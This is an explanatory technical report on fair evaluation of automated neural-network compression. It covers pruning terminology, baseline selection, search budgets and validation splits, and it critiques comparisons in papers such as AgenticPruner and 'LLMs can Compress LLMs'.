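# Evaluating Automated Model Compression Fairly: Baselines, Fine-Tuning Budgets and Selected Checkpoints

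## What automated compression pipelines do and what their comparisons claim

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller or faster while keeping its accuracy close to the original's. Engineers use it to cut the cost of running large networks and to fit them onto phones and other small devices. They can store the network's numbers at lower precision (quantization), train a small network to imitate a large one (distillation), or delete parts of the network (pruning). Whichever method they choose, they have to decide how much to compress each layer, and layers differ greatly in how much compression they tolerate. An automated compression pipeline gives such decisions to a search algorithm, a learned policy or an agent built on a language model.

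Developers of these pipelines usually publish a table in which the automatically compressed network beats networks that experts compressed by hand. Whether the table supports their conclusion depends on how long each network trained, how many candidates its authors tried, and which images they used to choose among them.

### Pruning and its vocabulary

Pruning removes some of a neural network's weights, the numbers, adjusted during training, that it uses to compute its output. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) surveyed 81 papers in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* and found that nearly all the methods derive from one procedure. The network is trained until it stops improving. Each weight, or group of weights, then gets an importance score, often just its absolute size, and the lowest scorers are removed. This lowers accuracy, so the remaining network is trained for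 a while longer, a step known as fine-tuning. Many methods repeat the pruning and fine-tuning, removing a little in each round. There are alternatives, such as choosing a subnetwork before any training, but the benchmark in *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) still centres on this train-prune-retrain cycle.

Pruning methods differ in the shape of what they remove, which determines whether the smaller network runs faster. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, which leaves the nonzero weights scattered irregularly. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) points out that real acceleration then needs special software or hardware. Structured pruning removes whole channels (the parallel feature maps that a layer computes), attention heads or layers. This leaves a narrower or shallower dense network that standard hardware runs without special support.

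N:M sparsity lies in between. It keeps N of every M consecutive weights, so a 2:4 pattern keeps two in each group of four. The zeros can still fall in many places, which helps accuracy, but the pattern is regular enough for some chips to exploit. Cheng and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs have circuits for 2:4 sparsity. Networks can also be trained under such a pattern from the start, as in *Learning N:M Fine-grained Structured Sparse Neural Networks From Scratch* (2021). Even so, Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) caution in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, a survey for performance engineers, that the speed gains from sparsity are hard to quantify or guarantee.

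The pruning ratio is the fraction of parameters removed, but its value depends on which parameters are counted. If the pruned layers hold 80% of a network's parameters and a method deletes half of those, the ratio is 50% over the pruned layers and 40% over the whole model. Blalock and colleagues also found papers in which a "pruned" percentage meant the share of parameters that remained.

Parameter count also does not measure computation. The usual theoretical measure is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, or MACs, that the network needs for one input, which many papers call FLOPs. For a standard convolutional layer, this is the product of the output height and width, the numbers of input and output channels, and the filter height and width. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3×3 filters has 36,864 weights. It needs about 116 million MACs if its output is 56×56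 pixels, but only about 7 million if its output is 14×14. Deleting the same weights therefore saves sixteen times as much computation at the larger output size. Halving both the input and output channels cuts the layer's parameters and MACs to a quarter.

Even MAC counts for the same network vary between sources. Blalock and colleagues found published figures for AlexNet that ranged from 371 million to 1,500 million. They define "theoretical speedup" as the original MAC count divided by the new one. In this report, "speedup" alone means the ratio of two running times measured on the same device, which can be quite different.

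### Which images count as the test

Researchers should compare and choose candidate networks on a development split and use a separate test split only once, to measure the accuracy they report. If they pick the best of many candidates on some set of images and report its accuracy on those same images, part of the score may be luck, because choosing the highest score favors candidates that happened to do well on those images. This inflation of the score is called selection bias.

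ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark in most of the pruning literature, makes the distinction between validation and test sets confusing. Its standard version has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the organizers kept the test labels hidden for every year after 2010 to discourage people from tuning on them. Researchers could submit predictions to a server, but they mostly reported accuracy on the validation images, which was easier because they had those labels. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues use "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet because they observe that most papers both developed and tested their models on the validation images. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*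 (2023) describes the same habit.

Most papers use the official validation set as the test set, so a development split has to come from somewhere else, and the training images are the obvious source. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) sets aside 50,000 training images for development, trains on the other 1,231,167, and keeps the official validation images for the test. Because "validation accuracy" in a compression paper can refer to either the development split or the official validation set, readers need to check which one is meant.

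### AMC: learning how much to cut

Before automation, experts set each layer's pruning ratio by rules of thumb. They pruned little from the first layer, which is small and extracts basic features, and a lot from fully connected layers, which hold most of the parameters. They also pruned lightly wherever pruning hurt accuracy. These rules ignore the dependencies between layers, and a rule that suits one network may not suit another.

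*AMC* (AutoML for Model Compression), by He, Lin and colleagues (2018), was an influential early attempt to replace them. AMC leaves the scoring of weights to an existing method and searches only over how much to cut from each layer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that earned more. For each layer in turn, the program receives eleven numbers, including the layer's dimensions, its FLOPs, the FLOPs already saved in earlier layers and those still left in later ones. It returns a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the layer to keep. He and colleagues chose a continuous output because accuracy proved too sensitive to the exact ratio to use a short list of channel counts. They call this number "sparsity", but define it as the share of zeros for individual weights and the share kept for channels, so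 the ambiguity over ratios can occur within a single paper. One pass through all the layers is an episode, and a search consists of 100 episodes of wide exploration followed by 300 in which the random variation shrinks.

AMC's reward depends on the user's goal. When the user has a fixed budget, the reward is the negative of the error rate. This gives no incentive to shrink the network, so AMC enforces the budget by restricting the actions. If pruning every later layer as much as possible would still miss the target, it prunes the current layer more. When the user wants the smallest network without loss of accuracy, the reward is −Error × log(FLOPs), or the same formula with the parameter count in place of FLOPs. This reward is sensitive mainly to error but gives a small incentive to shrink the model.

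AMC computes the error right after pruning, with no fine-tuning, because training every candidate would take far too long. It fine-tunes only the best configuration, at the end. This shortcut works if candidates rank the same before and after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, He and colleagues cut the FLOPs of the Plain-20 network by half under four policies. With fine-tuning, accuracy on development images rose from 79.6% to 88.3% for a policy that prunes deep layers hardest, from 83.2% to 89.2% for one that prunes shallow layers hardest, from 84.0% to 89.7% for uniform pruning, and from 86.4% to 90.2% for AMC. The order held, though AMC's lead over uniform pruning shrank from 2.4 points to 0.5.

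He and colleagues kept the images used to compute the reward separate from the test set. On CIFAR-10, they split the 50,000 training images into 45,000 for training and 5,000 for the reward. On ImageNet, they took 3,000 images from the training set for the reward.

### AgenticPruner, step by step

Newer pipelines often put a language model where AMC had a policy trained from scratch. Esmat, Banisharif and Jannesari (2026), in *AgenticPruner*, describe a typical one. It performs structured pruning on image classifiers and aims at a chosen number of MACs. The user supplies a pretrained network, a target and a tolerance band. If T is the target, a pruned network with M MACs is acceptable when

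T × (1 − u) ≤ M ≤ T × (1 + o)

where u is the permitted undershoot and o the permitted overshoot. The authors allow less room above the target than below it, on the grounds that exceeding a compute budget may rule out a device altogether while falling short of it does no such harm. They name 1% over and 5% under as typical, but the settings vary by network. For ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, the target is 2.06 billion MACs with 5% over and 15% under, so anything from about 1.75 to 2.16 billion will do. For DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the band runs from 20% under to 1% over.

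Three agents share the decisions. The profiling agent identifies how many MACs each layer uses and which layers depend on one another, meaning that removing a channel from one forces a removal from another. The master agent keeps the history of attempts and steers the search. The analysis agent proposes the pruning settings using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic. The main text links the language model to the analysis agent, but the appendix prints prompts for all three agents and counts model calls from each. The language model gets no training for the task and instead works from the record of earlier attempts in its prompt.

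After profiling, the pipeline repeats the following cycle, which the authors call a revision.

1. The master agent goes over the history, flags settings that led to failures, and either stops the search or passes on guidance.
2. The analysis agent proposes a configuration. For a convolutional network this is a channel pruning ratio, a criterion for ranking channels and a multiple to which channel counts must round. For a vision transformer it is a set of multipliers for different groups of layers.
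3. A checking routine corrects settings that would break the network or cut too deep.
4. The pruning code applies the configuration to the original pretrained weights, never to the output of an earlier revision. It ranks channels by a Taylor score, the size of weight times gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change without them.
5. The code counts the MACs. A network outside the band goes into the history and gets no training. A network inside it gets five epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning on a 30% subset of the ImageNet training images, about 384,000, and joins the list of candidates with its accuracy.

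The published log for ResNet-50 shows an example of this cycle. The first proposal, a channel ratio of 0.350, gave 1.65 billion MACs, which was too few. The next two proposals raised the ratio when they should have lowered it, and the count fell to 0.64 billion. The fourth lowered the ratio, and after several smaller corrections the ninth, at 0.320, gave 1.78 billion, which was within the band.

The search continues after the first success. According to the main text, it ends after three consecutive revisions inside the band with little variation in accuracy, while the fuller algorithm in the appendix allows up to 30 further revisions after the first valid one. In both versions, the pipeline then takes the candidate with the highest accuracy after the short fine-tuning and trains it on the full training set with the unpruned network as a teacher, for up to 100 epochs if it is a convolutional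 network and up to 300 if it is a transformer. The accuracy in the main results is measured on ImageNet's official validation images. Esmat and colleagues do not state clearly which images they used to score the candidates during the search.

Other pipelines automate more of the work or automate it differently. *AutoCompress* (Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2026) turns the choice of architecture into a problem that gradient-based optimization can handle, without using a language model. It guides the optimization with models of latency, throughput and memory on the serving hardware. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), an agent picks the layers to prune in another language model, and the system returns to an earlier checkpoint when an attempt fails. The agent in *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) has open access to the weights and writes its own analysis code. *CompressionBench* (2026) gives coding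 agents a source model, a storage limit, a time budget and a set of questions for local testing. The agents choose the compression algorithm and write the code that runs the compressed model.

### Three claims in one table

Suppose a table lists two ResNet-50s with 2.0 billion MACs each, one pruned by hand with 76% accuracy and one compressed by an automated pipeline with 77%. (The numbers are invented.) A reader might draw three different conclusions from the one-point difference in accuracy.

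The modest claim is that someone who needs a classifier of that size should use the pipeline's model. Because this claim is only about the finished model, it doesn't matter whether the extra point of accuracy came from better pruning or longer training, as long as both models are scored on the same held-out images and their MACs are counted the same way.

A stronger conclusion is that the pipeline's search finds better configurations than another search or a person does. Judging this requires knowing where the extra point of accuracy came from, since it may come from better starting weights, longer fine-tuning or a teacher network rather than from the choice of where to prune. Blalock and colleagues list such confounders, down to the software library. Pruning papers rarely compare with one another, and they seldom control for these factors. AMC's comparison on Plain-20 is controlled, testing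 four policies on the same network with the same cut in FLOPs. Its comparison on VGG-16, a larger network, is with earlier methods that also differ in how they prune, so a gap there may not come from the layer-wise ratios alone.

The third conclusion is that the language-model agent contributes something that simpler automation lacks. To test this, one keeps the rest of the pipeline and replaces only the agent, for instance with random sampling from the same set of configurations. A clean replacement is difficult when people have already narrowed the agent's choices. AgenticPruner's prompts for vision transformers, for example, cap the cut to one group of layers at 40% and to another at 15%, and forbid any cut to two other groups. A random search without these limits would have to explore many configurations that the agent never considers, and it might perform worse for that reason alone.

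Two published ablations (experiments that remove or replace one component) show that the choice of control determines which question is answered. Esmat and colleagues replaced the analysis agent with fixed rules, and separately ran random and grid search. Jafari, Bilwal and colleagues (2026) tested *APQF*, a later pipeline from the same university that adds quantization. They compared it with uniform compression, withheld the profiling data from the language model, and tried six language models as planners. On one network all six reached between 97.4% and 97.9%, which suggests that the choice of language model matters little there. Testing whether a language model is needed at all requires a control that has the same profiling data and no language model.

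| Claim | What may differ between rows | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| This final model is good | How each model came about | The task; test images that played no part in any choice; the operating point (the size or speed at which accuracy is compared) and the way of measuring it |
| This search finds better configurations | The search algorithm | Everything the model claim needs, plus the original weights, the pruning method, the set of allowed configurations, the search budget, the fine-tuning budget and the rule for picking the final checkpoint |
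| This agent adds something | Only the part that makes the decisions | Everything the search claim needs, plus the profiling data, the history of attempts, the tools and any limits or hints that people wrote into the prompts |

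## Choosing baselines

Anyone who claims that a pipeline finds better configurations has to compare its results with baselines, which come from pruning the same network in other ways. A good set of baselines rules out less interesting explanations for a high score. The starting network may have been unusually accurate, or fine-tuning may repair almost any pruned network on that task. The scoring rule, which the developers took from earlier work, may account for the whole lead, with the search adding nothing. A single weak baseline can't rule out any of these explanations.

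### What pruning papers used to compare

Pruning papers have often used too few baselines. In a 2020 survey of 81 papers, Blalock and colleagues found that more than a quarter compared against no earlier pruning method and another quarter against only one. Hardly any compared against more than three, and dozens of published methods never appeared in a later comparison. This was partly because researchers tested on different datasets and architectures. The 81 papers used 49 datasets and 132 architectures, and the most common pairing, the VGG-16 network on ImageNet, appeared in only 22 of them. Some researchers also reinvented older methods. A 2015 paper presented magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, as new, although it had appeared in a 1989 paper.

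Blalock and colleagues recommended that researchers test on at least three pairs of dataset and architecture, including large modern ones, and report the reduction in both parameters and MACs. They also wanted every comparison to include the unpruned model and the trade-off curves of competing methods, with all methods sharing the same libraries, data loading and other code as far as possible. To make this easier, they released ShrinkBench, an open-source library with pretrained models, standard training routines and five simple pruning methods to use as baselines. Two are versions of magnitude pruning, two use the product of weight and gradient, and one prunes at random.

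Those counts describe the literature of the 2010s. *A Comprehensive Study of Structural Pruning for Vision Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PruningBench, a benchmark that runs 16 structured pruning methods through one framework. The paper also listed 13 well-known methods with the number of rival methods each was compared against in its original paper. Six of the 13 were compared against at most one.

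### Six baselines and what each rules out

A reasonable set for an automated pipeline, roughly in order of cost, is:

1. The unpruned model, with the same starting weights for every method. Its accuracy is the reference for any claim about loss, and sharing the weights rules out a lead that comes from a better starting network.
2. An official smaller model of similar cost, usually the next size down in the same family. It rules out the possibility that users could download an equally good network and skip the pruning.
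3. Random pruning to the same cost. It rules out the possibility that fine-tuning would have rescued any choice of what to remove.
4. A uniform ratio in every layer, with the pipeline's own rule for scoring weights or channels. Only the split between layers then differs, so a lead can't come from the scoring rule.
5. Global magnitude pruning, which ranks all the weights or channels in the network together by size. This cuts some layers more than others without any search, so it rules out the possibility that a simple sort would have found an equally good split.
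6. The strongest current method that people designed by hand, run in the same code. It rules out a victory over weak or outdated rivals only.

Looking up the unpruned model and the official smaller one takes almost no effort. Every other baseline needs a pruning run and, for image classifiers, usually a long fine-tuning run. Another option is to train the small network from scratch. *Small LLMs* (2026) found that this matched structured pruning of language models when both used the same total number of training tokens, so this option has more to do with training budgets than with baselines.

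### The unpruned model and its smaller sibling

Blalock and colleagues tested how much the starting weights matter. They trained a ResNet-56 image classifier twice, with two different learning rates, and pruned each copy by weight size, either across the whole network (global pruning) or within each layer. The two pruning methods gave similar accuracy with one set of weights, but global pruning was more accurate at high compression with the other.

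Many papers try to correct for different starting weights by reporting the change in accuracy from the unpruned model, but this didn't help in a comparison using two sets of weights. Layerwise pruning from the second set still appeared to beat global pruning from the first, although it never beat global pruning from the same weights. In results tables, different starting points show up as varying baseline accuracies. In AgenticPruner's table for ResNet-50, these range from 76.10% to 76.79%, a spread as large as many of the differences that pruning papers report.

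The official smaller model is a useful baseline because users could download it instead of the compressed one. Esmat and colleagues pruned ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional image classifier, from 15.39 billion to 8.17 billion MACs, and the result scored 82.34% on ImageNet. The official ConvNeXt-Small, from the same family, scores 83.14% with 8.71 billion. Someone who wants a network with about that many MACs would therefore do better to download ConvNeXt-Small, unless the 6% saving in MACs matters more than 0.8 points of accuracy.

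The saving in computation doesn't close the accuracy gap either. In their discussion, Esmat and colleagues compare the pruned network with ConvNeXt-Tiny, which they list at 81.3% and 4.5 billion MACs, and say theirs uses "only moderately more computation". It uses about 1.8 times as much. Linear interpolation between their figures for Tiny and Small gives roughly 82.9% at the pruned network's 8.17 billion MACs, still half a point above its accuracy.

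To its credit, the paper includes the official ConvNeXt-Small in its results table, along with a rival pruning method that reached 83.17% at 8.48 billion MACs. However, it labels its own row "ConvNeXt-S (Ours)", and readers can tell that the network began as ConvNeXt-Base only from its starting accuracy of 83.83%. Readers can catch this kind of fault by ignoring the names and finding the unpruned row with the closest MAC count.

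The smaller model used as a baseline can come from a different family than the compressed one. Blalock and colleagues plotted published pruning results on ImageNet against families of unpruned networks. Pruned models sometimes beat unpruned networks from their own family with the same number of parameters or operations, but they rarely beat a better architecture. Pruning helped most where the original design was inefficient. A pipeline that greatly shrinks an old network may still do worse than a newer, unpruned one.

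There is a similar case with language models. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) removed 46% of the weights of Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot model with 13 billion parameters, leaving as many as in Vicuna-7B. They tested both models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The small dense model scored 46.7%, and the large one scored 46.3% with the best of three pruning methods. The sparse models were therefore no more accurate, and unstructured sparsity is also harder to turn into speed.

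### Random pruning, which is sometimes hard to beat

*Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Li, Adamczewski and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of random pruning: removing channels at random anywhere in the network, removing them at random within layers whose pruning ratios are set in advance, and choosing the ratios at random but picking the channels with an ordinary score. Comparing a pipeline with randomly chosen channels tests its scoring rule. Developers usually claim that their pipeline divides the cuts between layers well, which a comparison with randomly chosen ratios tests.

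In PruningBench, choosing channels at random works almost as well as the best scoring rule in some settings and much worse in others. Li, Li and colleagues cut the MACs of ResNet-50 eightfold on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using 12 scoring rules and the same fine-tuning for every network. Random choice came third, with 76.13% accuracy against 76.99% for the best rule and 78.35% for the unpruned network. With ViT-small, a vision transformer, on ImageNet, random choice came second at a twofold cut, with 68.81% against 69.25%. At a fourfold cut, it fell to 27.72%, while the best rule kept 59.95%. A random baseline is therefore of little use in judging a pipeline unless the developers run it on the same network at the same level of compression. Where random choice does almost as well as the other methods, the setting is too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

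Li, Adamczewski and colleagues drew a pruning ratio for each layer at random and kept the set if the network's total MACs came within two percentage points of the target. They then used an ordinary score, such as the size of a channel's weights, to choose which channels to remove. They built 100 networks this way, adjusted each one's weights so that its internal outputs resembled the original's, and measured accuracy. Finally, they fine-tuned the best five for five epochs and fully fine-tuned the best of those.

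This procedure did about as well as AMC's learned policy. On MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, random ratios gave an ImageNet error of 29.10% with 70.9% of the original MACs, and AMC gave 29.20% with 70.0%, both after 120 epochs. On ResNet-56 with CIFAR-10, random ratios gave an error of 6.52% and AMC 8.1%, both with about half the MACs. The MobileNetV2 comparison is more trustworthy because Li, Adamczewski and colleagues took AMC's numbers from its paper and list no fine-tuning length for the ResNet-56 result.

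MetaPruning, which searches over architectures with an evolutionary algorithm, did slightly better than random pruning ratios on ResNet-50 (24.60% error against 24.87%), but it had 160 epochs of fine-tuning while the random baseline had 120. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues also point out that MetaPruning starts from a modified network.

Choosing ratios at random still involves some human judgement. The procedure sets a minimum, close to the overall target, for how much of each layer to keep, which steers the draws away from the worst configurations. It is also a search, since it picks the best of 100 attempts, so a fair comparison would give the pipeline and the random baseline the same number of attempts.

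### Uniform ratios and magnitude pruning

Li, Li and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the cuts between layers, pruning ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same magnitude score each time. The first removed an equal share of channels from every group of connected layers, the second ranked channels across the whole network, and the third did the same as the second but kept at least 10% of each group. The unpruned network's accuracy was 76.13%.

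| Cut in MACs | Uniform ratio | Global ranking | Global ranking with a 10% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 70.98% | 73.03% | 73.68% |
| 3× | 69.17% | 63.49% | 71.81% |
| 4× | 66.05% | 56.07% | 69.87% |

A pipeline that reached 72% at a twofold cut in the same setting would beat the uniform baseline by a point but lose to a plain global ranking. At a fourfold cut, the global ranking is instead the easy baseline to beat, because it removes nearly all the channels from some layers and leaves a network that fine-tuning can't repair. Esmat and colleagues argue that a global threshold prunes some layers too much and others too little under a MAC limit. The benchmark supports their argument, but it also suggests that a one-line safeguard solves most of the problem. Their main results include no global magnitude baseline, with or without such a safeguard.

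The best simple method can also depend on whether compression is measured in parameters or MACs. Blalock and colleagues pruned individual weights of ResNet-18 on ImageNet and found that global ranking was more accurate than layerwise ranking at the same number of parameters, but less accurate at the same number of MACs. A pipeline with a MAC target therefore needs baselines with the same number of MACs.

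Simple pruning can also look weaker than it is if nobody has tuned it. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) compared magnitude pruning with two more elaborate techniques in over 4,000 experiments on ResNet-50 and a Transformer for English-to-German translation. Variational dropout learns a noise level for each weight and removes the noisiest weights, and L0 regularization penalizes the number of nonzero weights during training. Both can learn to prune some layers more than others, while the magnitude pruning removed the same fraction from every layer. On the translation model, the elaborate methods did best at low and medium sparsity and magnitude pruning at high sparsity. On ResNet-50, variational dropout matched or beat magnitude pruning.

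Gale and colleagues then improved magnitude pruning on ResNet-50 by hand. They left the first layer unpruned, capped the last layer at 80% sparsity and trained for 1.5 times as many steps. With 80% of its weights removed, the network reached 76.52% accuracy, which is 0.17 points below the unpruned network and 0.41 points above AMC's published result. The longer training accounts for part of the margin over AMC, so that margin doesn't isolate the difference between automated search and hand-chosen rules. Still, a well-tuned simple baseline would have changed the comparison in AMC's table.

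PruningBench supports a similar view of structured pruning. Across 645 pruned models, no method was consistently best, but magnitude scores finished in the top five of most rankings. The rankings changed with the level of compression. On ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100, one version of magnitude scoring came ninth out of 12 at a twofold cut in MACs and first at an eightfold cut. HRank, which scores channels from the network's internal outputs, came last at every level and took over 34 minutes per pruning step, compared with about a seventh of a second for magnitude scoring.

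Magnitude pruning is a much weaker baseline for large language models. These models usually aren't retrained after pruning, so the damage from removing the wrong weights remains. Wanda, a method from 2023, scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the typical size of its inputs, estimated from a small sample of text. SparseGPT, from the same year, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

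In the Vicuna-13B experiment above, magnitude pruning scored 31.7% on MMLU, Wanda 45.3% and SparseGPT 46.3%. On the newer LLaMA-3.1-8B, *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) reports retained-ability scores, averaged over four measures, of 35.5 for magnitude pruning, 64.6 for Wanda and 71.4 for SparseGPT. However, Jaiswal and colleagues found magnitude pruning about as good as the others up to roughly 30% sparsity. Beyond that level, beating magnitude pruning proves little about a pipeline that prunes language models. Wanda with the same pruning ratio in every layer is the simple method to beat.

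### A missing control in "LLMs can Compress LLMs"

*LLMs can Compress LLMs*, by Kodathala and Vunnam, is an example of what happens without that baseline. A Gemini agent prunes two open Qwen3 language models. In each round it receives estimates of each layer's sensitivity and the results of the previous round, then chooses which layers to prune and how much to remove from each, between 1% and 15%. If perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rises by more than 15% in a round, the system counts the attempt as failed and undoes it.

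The results include only two pruned baselines, magnitude pruning in a 2:4 pattern and in a 4:8 pattern. On Qwen3-8B, the agent's model scored 56.67% on MMLU, compared with 36.29% for the 4:8 baseline, 31.35% for the 2:4 baseline and 77.38% for the unpruned model. On the factual questions of FreebaseQA, the agent's model scored 25.16% and the 4:8 baseline 1.33%, which Kodathala and Vunnam present as a 19-fold improvement.

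The agent's model has a better scoring rule and a looser sparsity pattern than the baselines, as well as an agent that divides the cuts between layers. For each layer the agent picks, the algorithm prunes individual weights by their Wanda scores. It does not restrict where the zeros may fall, so the pruning is unstructured. The baselines rank weights by magnitude alone and keep to N:M patterns.

| Pruned Qwen3-8B | Score for weights | Where zeros may fall | Ratio per layer | MMLU |
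|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:4 baseline | Magnitude | 2 in every 4 weights | Uniform | 31.35% |
| 4:8 baseline | Magnitude | 4 in every 8 weights | Uniform | 36.29% |
| Missing: Wanda in a 4:8 pattern | Wanda | 4 in every 8 weights | Uniform | Not reported |
| Missing: Wanda at a uniform ratio | Wanda | Anywhere in the layer | Uniform | Not reported |
| Agent's model | Wanda | Anywhere in the layer | Chosen by the agent | 56.67% |

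Wanda at a uniform ratio is the essential control, because it differs from the agent's model only in how the cuts are divided. The agent may well add something, but without this control nobody can tell how much of the 20.4-point lead comes from it. On Vicuna-13B, changing the scoring rule from magnitude to Wanda raised MMLU by 13.6 points with no agent and no change of pattern. That was a different model, so the remaining 6.8 points can't simply be credited to the agent, but the result shows that ordinary Wanda could plausibly account for much of the lead.

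Kodathala and Vunnam say they left out unstructured magnitude pruning and SparseGPT because recent work has shown that these methods suffer "even worse factual knowledge degradation than structured methods", by which they mean the N:M patterns. They cite *Compressing LLMs*, by Jaiswal and colleagues, but its results suggest the opposite. Several models with unstructured pruning stayed within 5% of the unpruned model's performance up to 20–25% sparsity on FreebaseQA and up to roughly 20–40% on MMLU. No model pruned with N:M patterns stayed within 5% on either test, and on FreebaseQA performance dropped by half or more.

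Unstructured pruning also failed badly on factual questions at higher sparsity, so their findings are no reason to expect uniform Wanda to score well on Qwen3-8B. But they do make it a stronger baseline than the N:M rivals. Kodathala and Vunnam describe in their own introduction how N:M models collapse on factual questions.

The missing run would also have taken little compute, since the pipeline already computes Wanda scores and needs no retraining. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes unstructured Wanda on the same Qwen3-8B model, though only at sparsities of 2.7% and 5.5%. If the aim was to compare with hardware-friendly patterns, better baselines were available for that too. *UniPruning* (2025) uses Wanda itself for 2:4 pruning and describes another method, ProxSparse, as the state of the art for that pattern.

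Kodathala and Vunnam give two final sparsities for the 8B model, 43.02% in the main results and 50.73% in the statistics on the agent's run. They don't explain the difference, but it can be worked out from the 2:4 baseline. A 2:4 pattern removes exactly half of the weights in the layers it touches, yet the listed sparsity of the 2:4 model is 42.40%. The pruned layers must therefore hold 42.40 / 50 = 84.8% of the parameters. Dividing 43.02% by 0.848 gives 50.73%. The same calculation for the 4B model converts 45.58% to 50.46%, which also matches the paper's second figure. So for the 8B model, 43.02% is the sparsity of the whole model and 50.73% is the sparsity of the pruned layers. A fair uniform control would remove 50.73% of the weights in every pruned layer.

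*QK-Wanda* (2026) proposes a variant of Wanda that treats a transformer's query and key weights together, and compares it with the original Wanda at the same sparsity. On Qwen2.5-32B at 30% sparsity, the variant averaged 72.32% over seven tasks and the original averaged 72.48%. A comparison with magnitude pruning alone might have made the variant look like an improvement.

Relative improvements over a collapsed baseline are a common sign of this fault. On FreebaseQA, the agent's model scored 19 times the baseline's 1.33%, but this was about half of the original model's 50.56%. On the 4B model, the gain was fourfold, from 0.51% to 2.08%, but the unpruned model scored 32.43%.

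### Copying a rival's numbers or running it again

Once developers have picked the strongest current method, they can copy its published accuracy or run it themselves. Copying is common because running a method takes a lot of compute. Esmat and colleagues allow a pruned convolutional network 100 epochs, so repeating ten competing methods would take up to 1,000 epochs for a single architecture. They took most of the competing methods' numbers from the original papers. Copying also has a scientific advantage, since a method's inventors have probably tuned it better than a competitor would.

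A copied result depends on the conditions of the original experiment. Blalock and colleagues collected published ResNet-50 results from papers that all used unstructured magnitude pruning but differed in implementation, pruning schedule and fine-tuning. The results varied almost as much as those of entirely different pruning methods. A lead of half a point over a copied number could come from any of these differences. Developers who copy numbers should at least report the starting accuracy and the number of fine-tuning epochs beside each one. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues do this for epochs, which range from 25 to 480 in their ResNet-50 list.

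Running the rival in the same code removes those differences but creates two new risks, implementation errors and poor tuning. Gale and colleagues, who took more care than most, wrote their own versions of variational dropout and L0 regularization, checked each by reproducing results from the original paper, and set no limit on the tuning of any method. Even so, L0 regularization failed on ResNet-50. Across hundreds of runs, it either removed nothing or left a network that guessed at random, though they concede that some untried setting might have worked. A developer promoting a competing method could have stopped after ten runs and reported the failure as a win for that method.

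Benchmarks face the same risks. Li, Li and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning settings for all methods, which controls the comparison but may suit some methods better than others. They tuned each sparsity regularizer (an extra training stage that pushes weights towards zero before pruning) separately for each task, but the regularizers improved accuracy in only 57.3% of the experiments that used one. Either these regularizers help less than their inventors reported, or they need more tuning than is practical in a benchmark of 16 methods.

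Using a competing method's official code reduces the risk of errors, and *Small LLMs* used it without modification for Wanda and SparseGPT. But official code doesn't guarantee good settings. When a competing method had no published result at the size they needed, Esmat and colleagues ran its official code with the recommended settings, which its inventors may have chosen for a different network or for less compression.

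The safest procedure is to reproduce a competing method's published result in its original setting before running the method in the shared setup, with the same starting weights and fine-tuning. Developers should report both the published and re-run numbers. If the re-run number is much lower at the same compression level, readers should suspect the re-run before they credit the new pipeline.

Esmat and colleagues only partly controlled for fine-tuning when they compared their method with Isomorphic Pruning, the hand-designed method that theirs builds on. They report its published results and also ran it with identical fine-tuning, but their tables don't mark which results are published and which are reruns. The version of ResNet-50 in the accuracy table has 15.05 million parameters and the one in the latency table has 15.31 million, so the two rows may well describe different networks.

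## Giving each method the same search effort

Comparing against the right baselines is still unfair if nobody has tuned them. An automated pipeline tries many configurations and keeps the best, while a uniform pruning ratio copied from a paper is a single try. If the pipeline scores higher, some of its lead may come from the extra tries, and readers can't tell how much from a table of final accuracies.

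An ablation by Esmat and colleagues suggests how much search effort can matter. They capped the number of revisions that AgenticPruner could make on ResNet-50 and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. The final ImageNet accuracy was 71.23% with one revision, 74.56% with five, 75.89% with ten and 77.04% with a cap of 50, of which the search used 31. Search effort probably doesn't explain the whole gap of almost six points between one revision and the cap of 50. The single-revision network was smaller, with 1.52 billion MACs against 1.77 billion. The winning candidate also appears at the tenth revision in the published log, so a search capped at ten should have found it, and the last 1.15 points may be run-to-run variation.

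Hand-made rules also improve with a few tries. A developer who ran PruningBench's global magnitude ranking once at a fourfold cut in MACs, without trying the 10% floor, would have reported a baseline almost 14 points too weak.

### Random search in neural architecture search

Researchers in neural architecture search, which automates the design of a network's layers and connections, ran into this problem before pruning researchers did. The simplest way to use a search budget is to draw configurations at random. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes two baselines that do this. Random sampling draws one architecture and returns it, so its expected accuracy is the average over the search space. Random search draws many, evaluates each one and keeps the best. A method that beats random sampling has found a better-than-average architecture,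 but perhaps only because it tried more of them. If it also beats random search with the same budget and the same way of evaluating candidates, its advantage doesn't come from trying more architectures.

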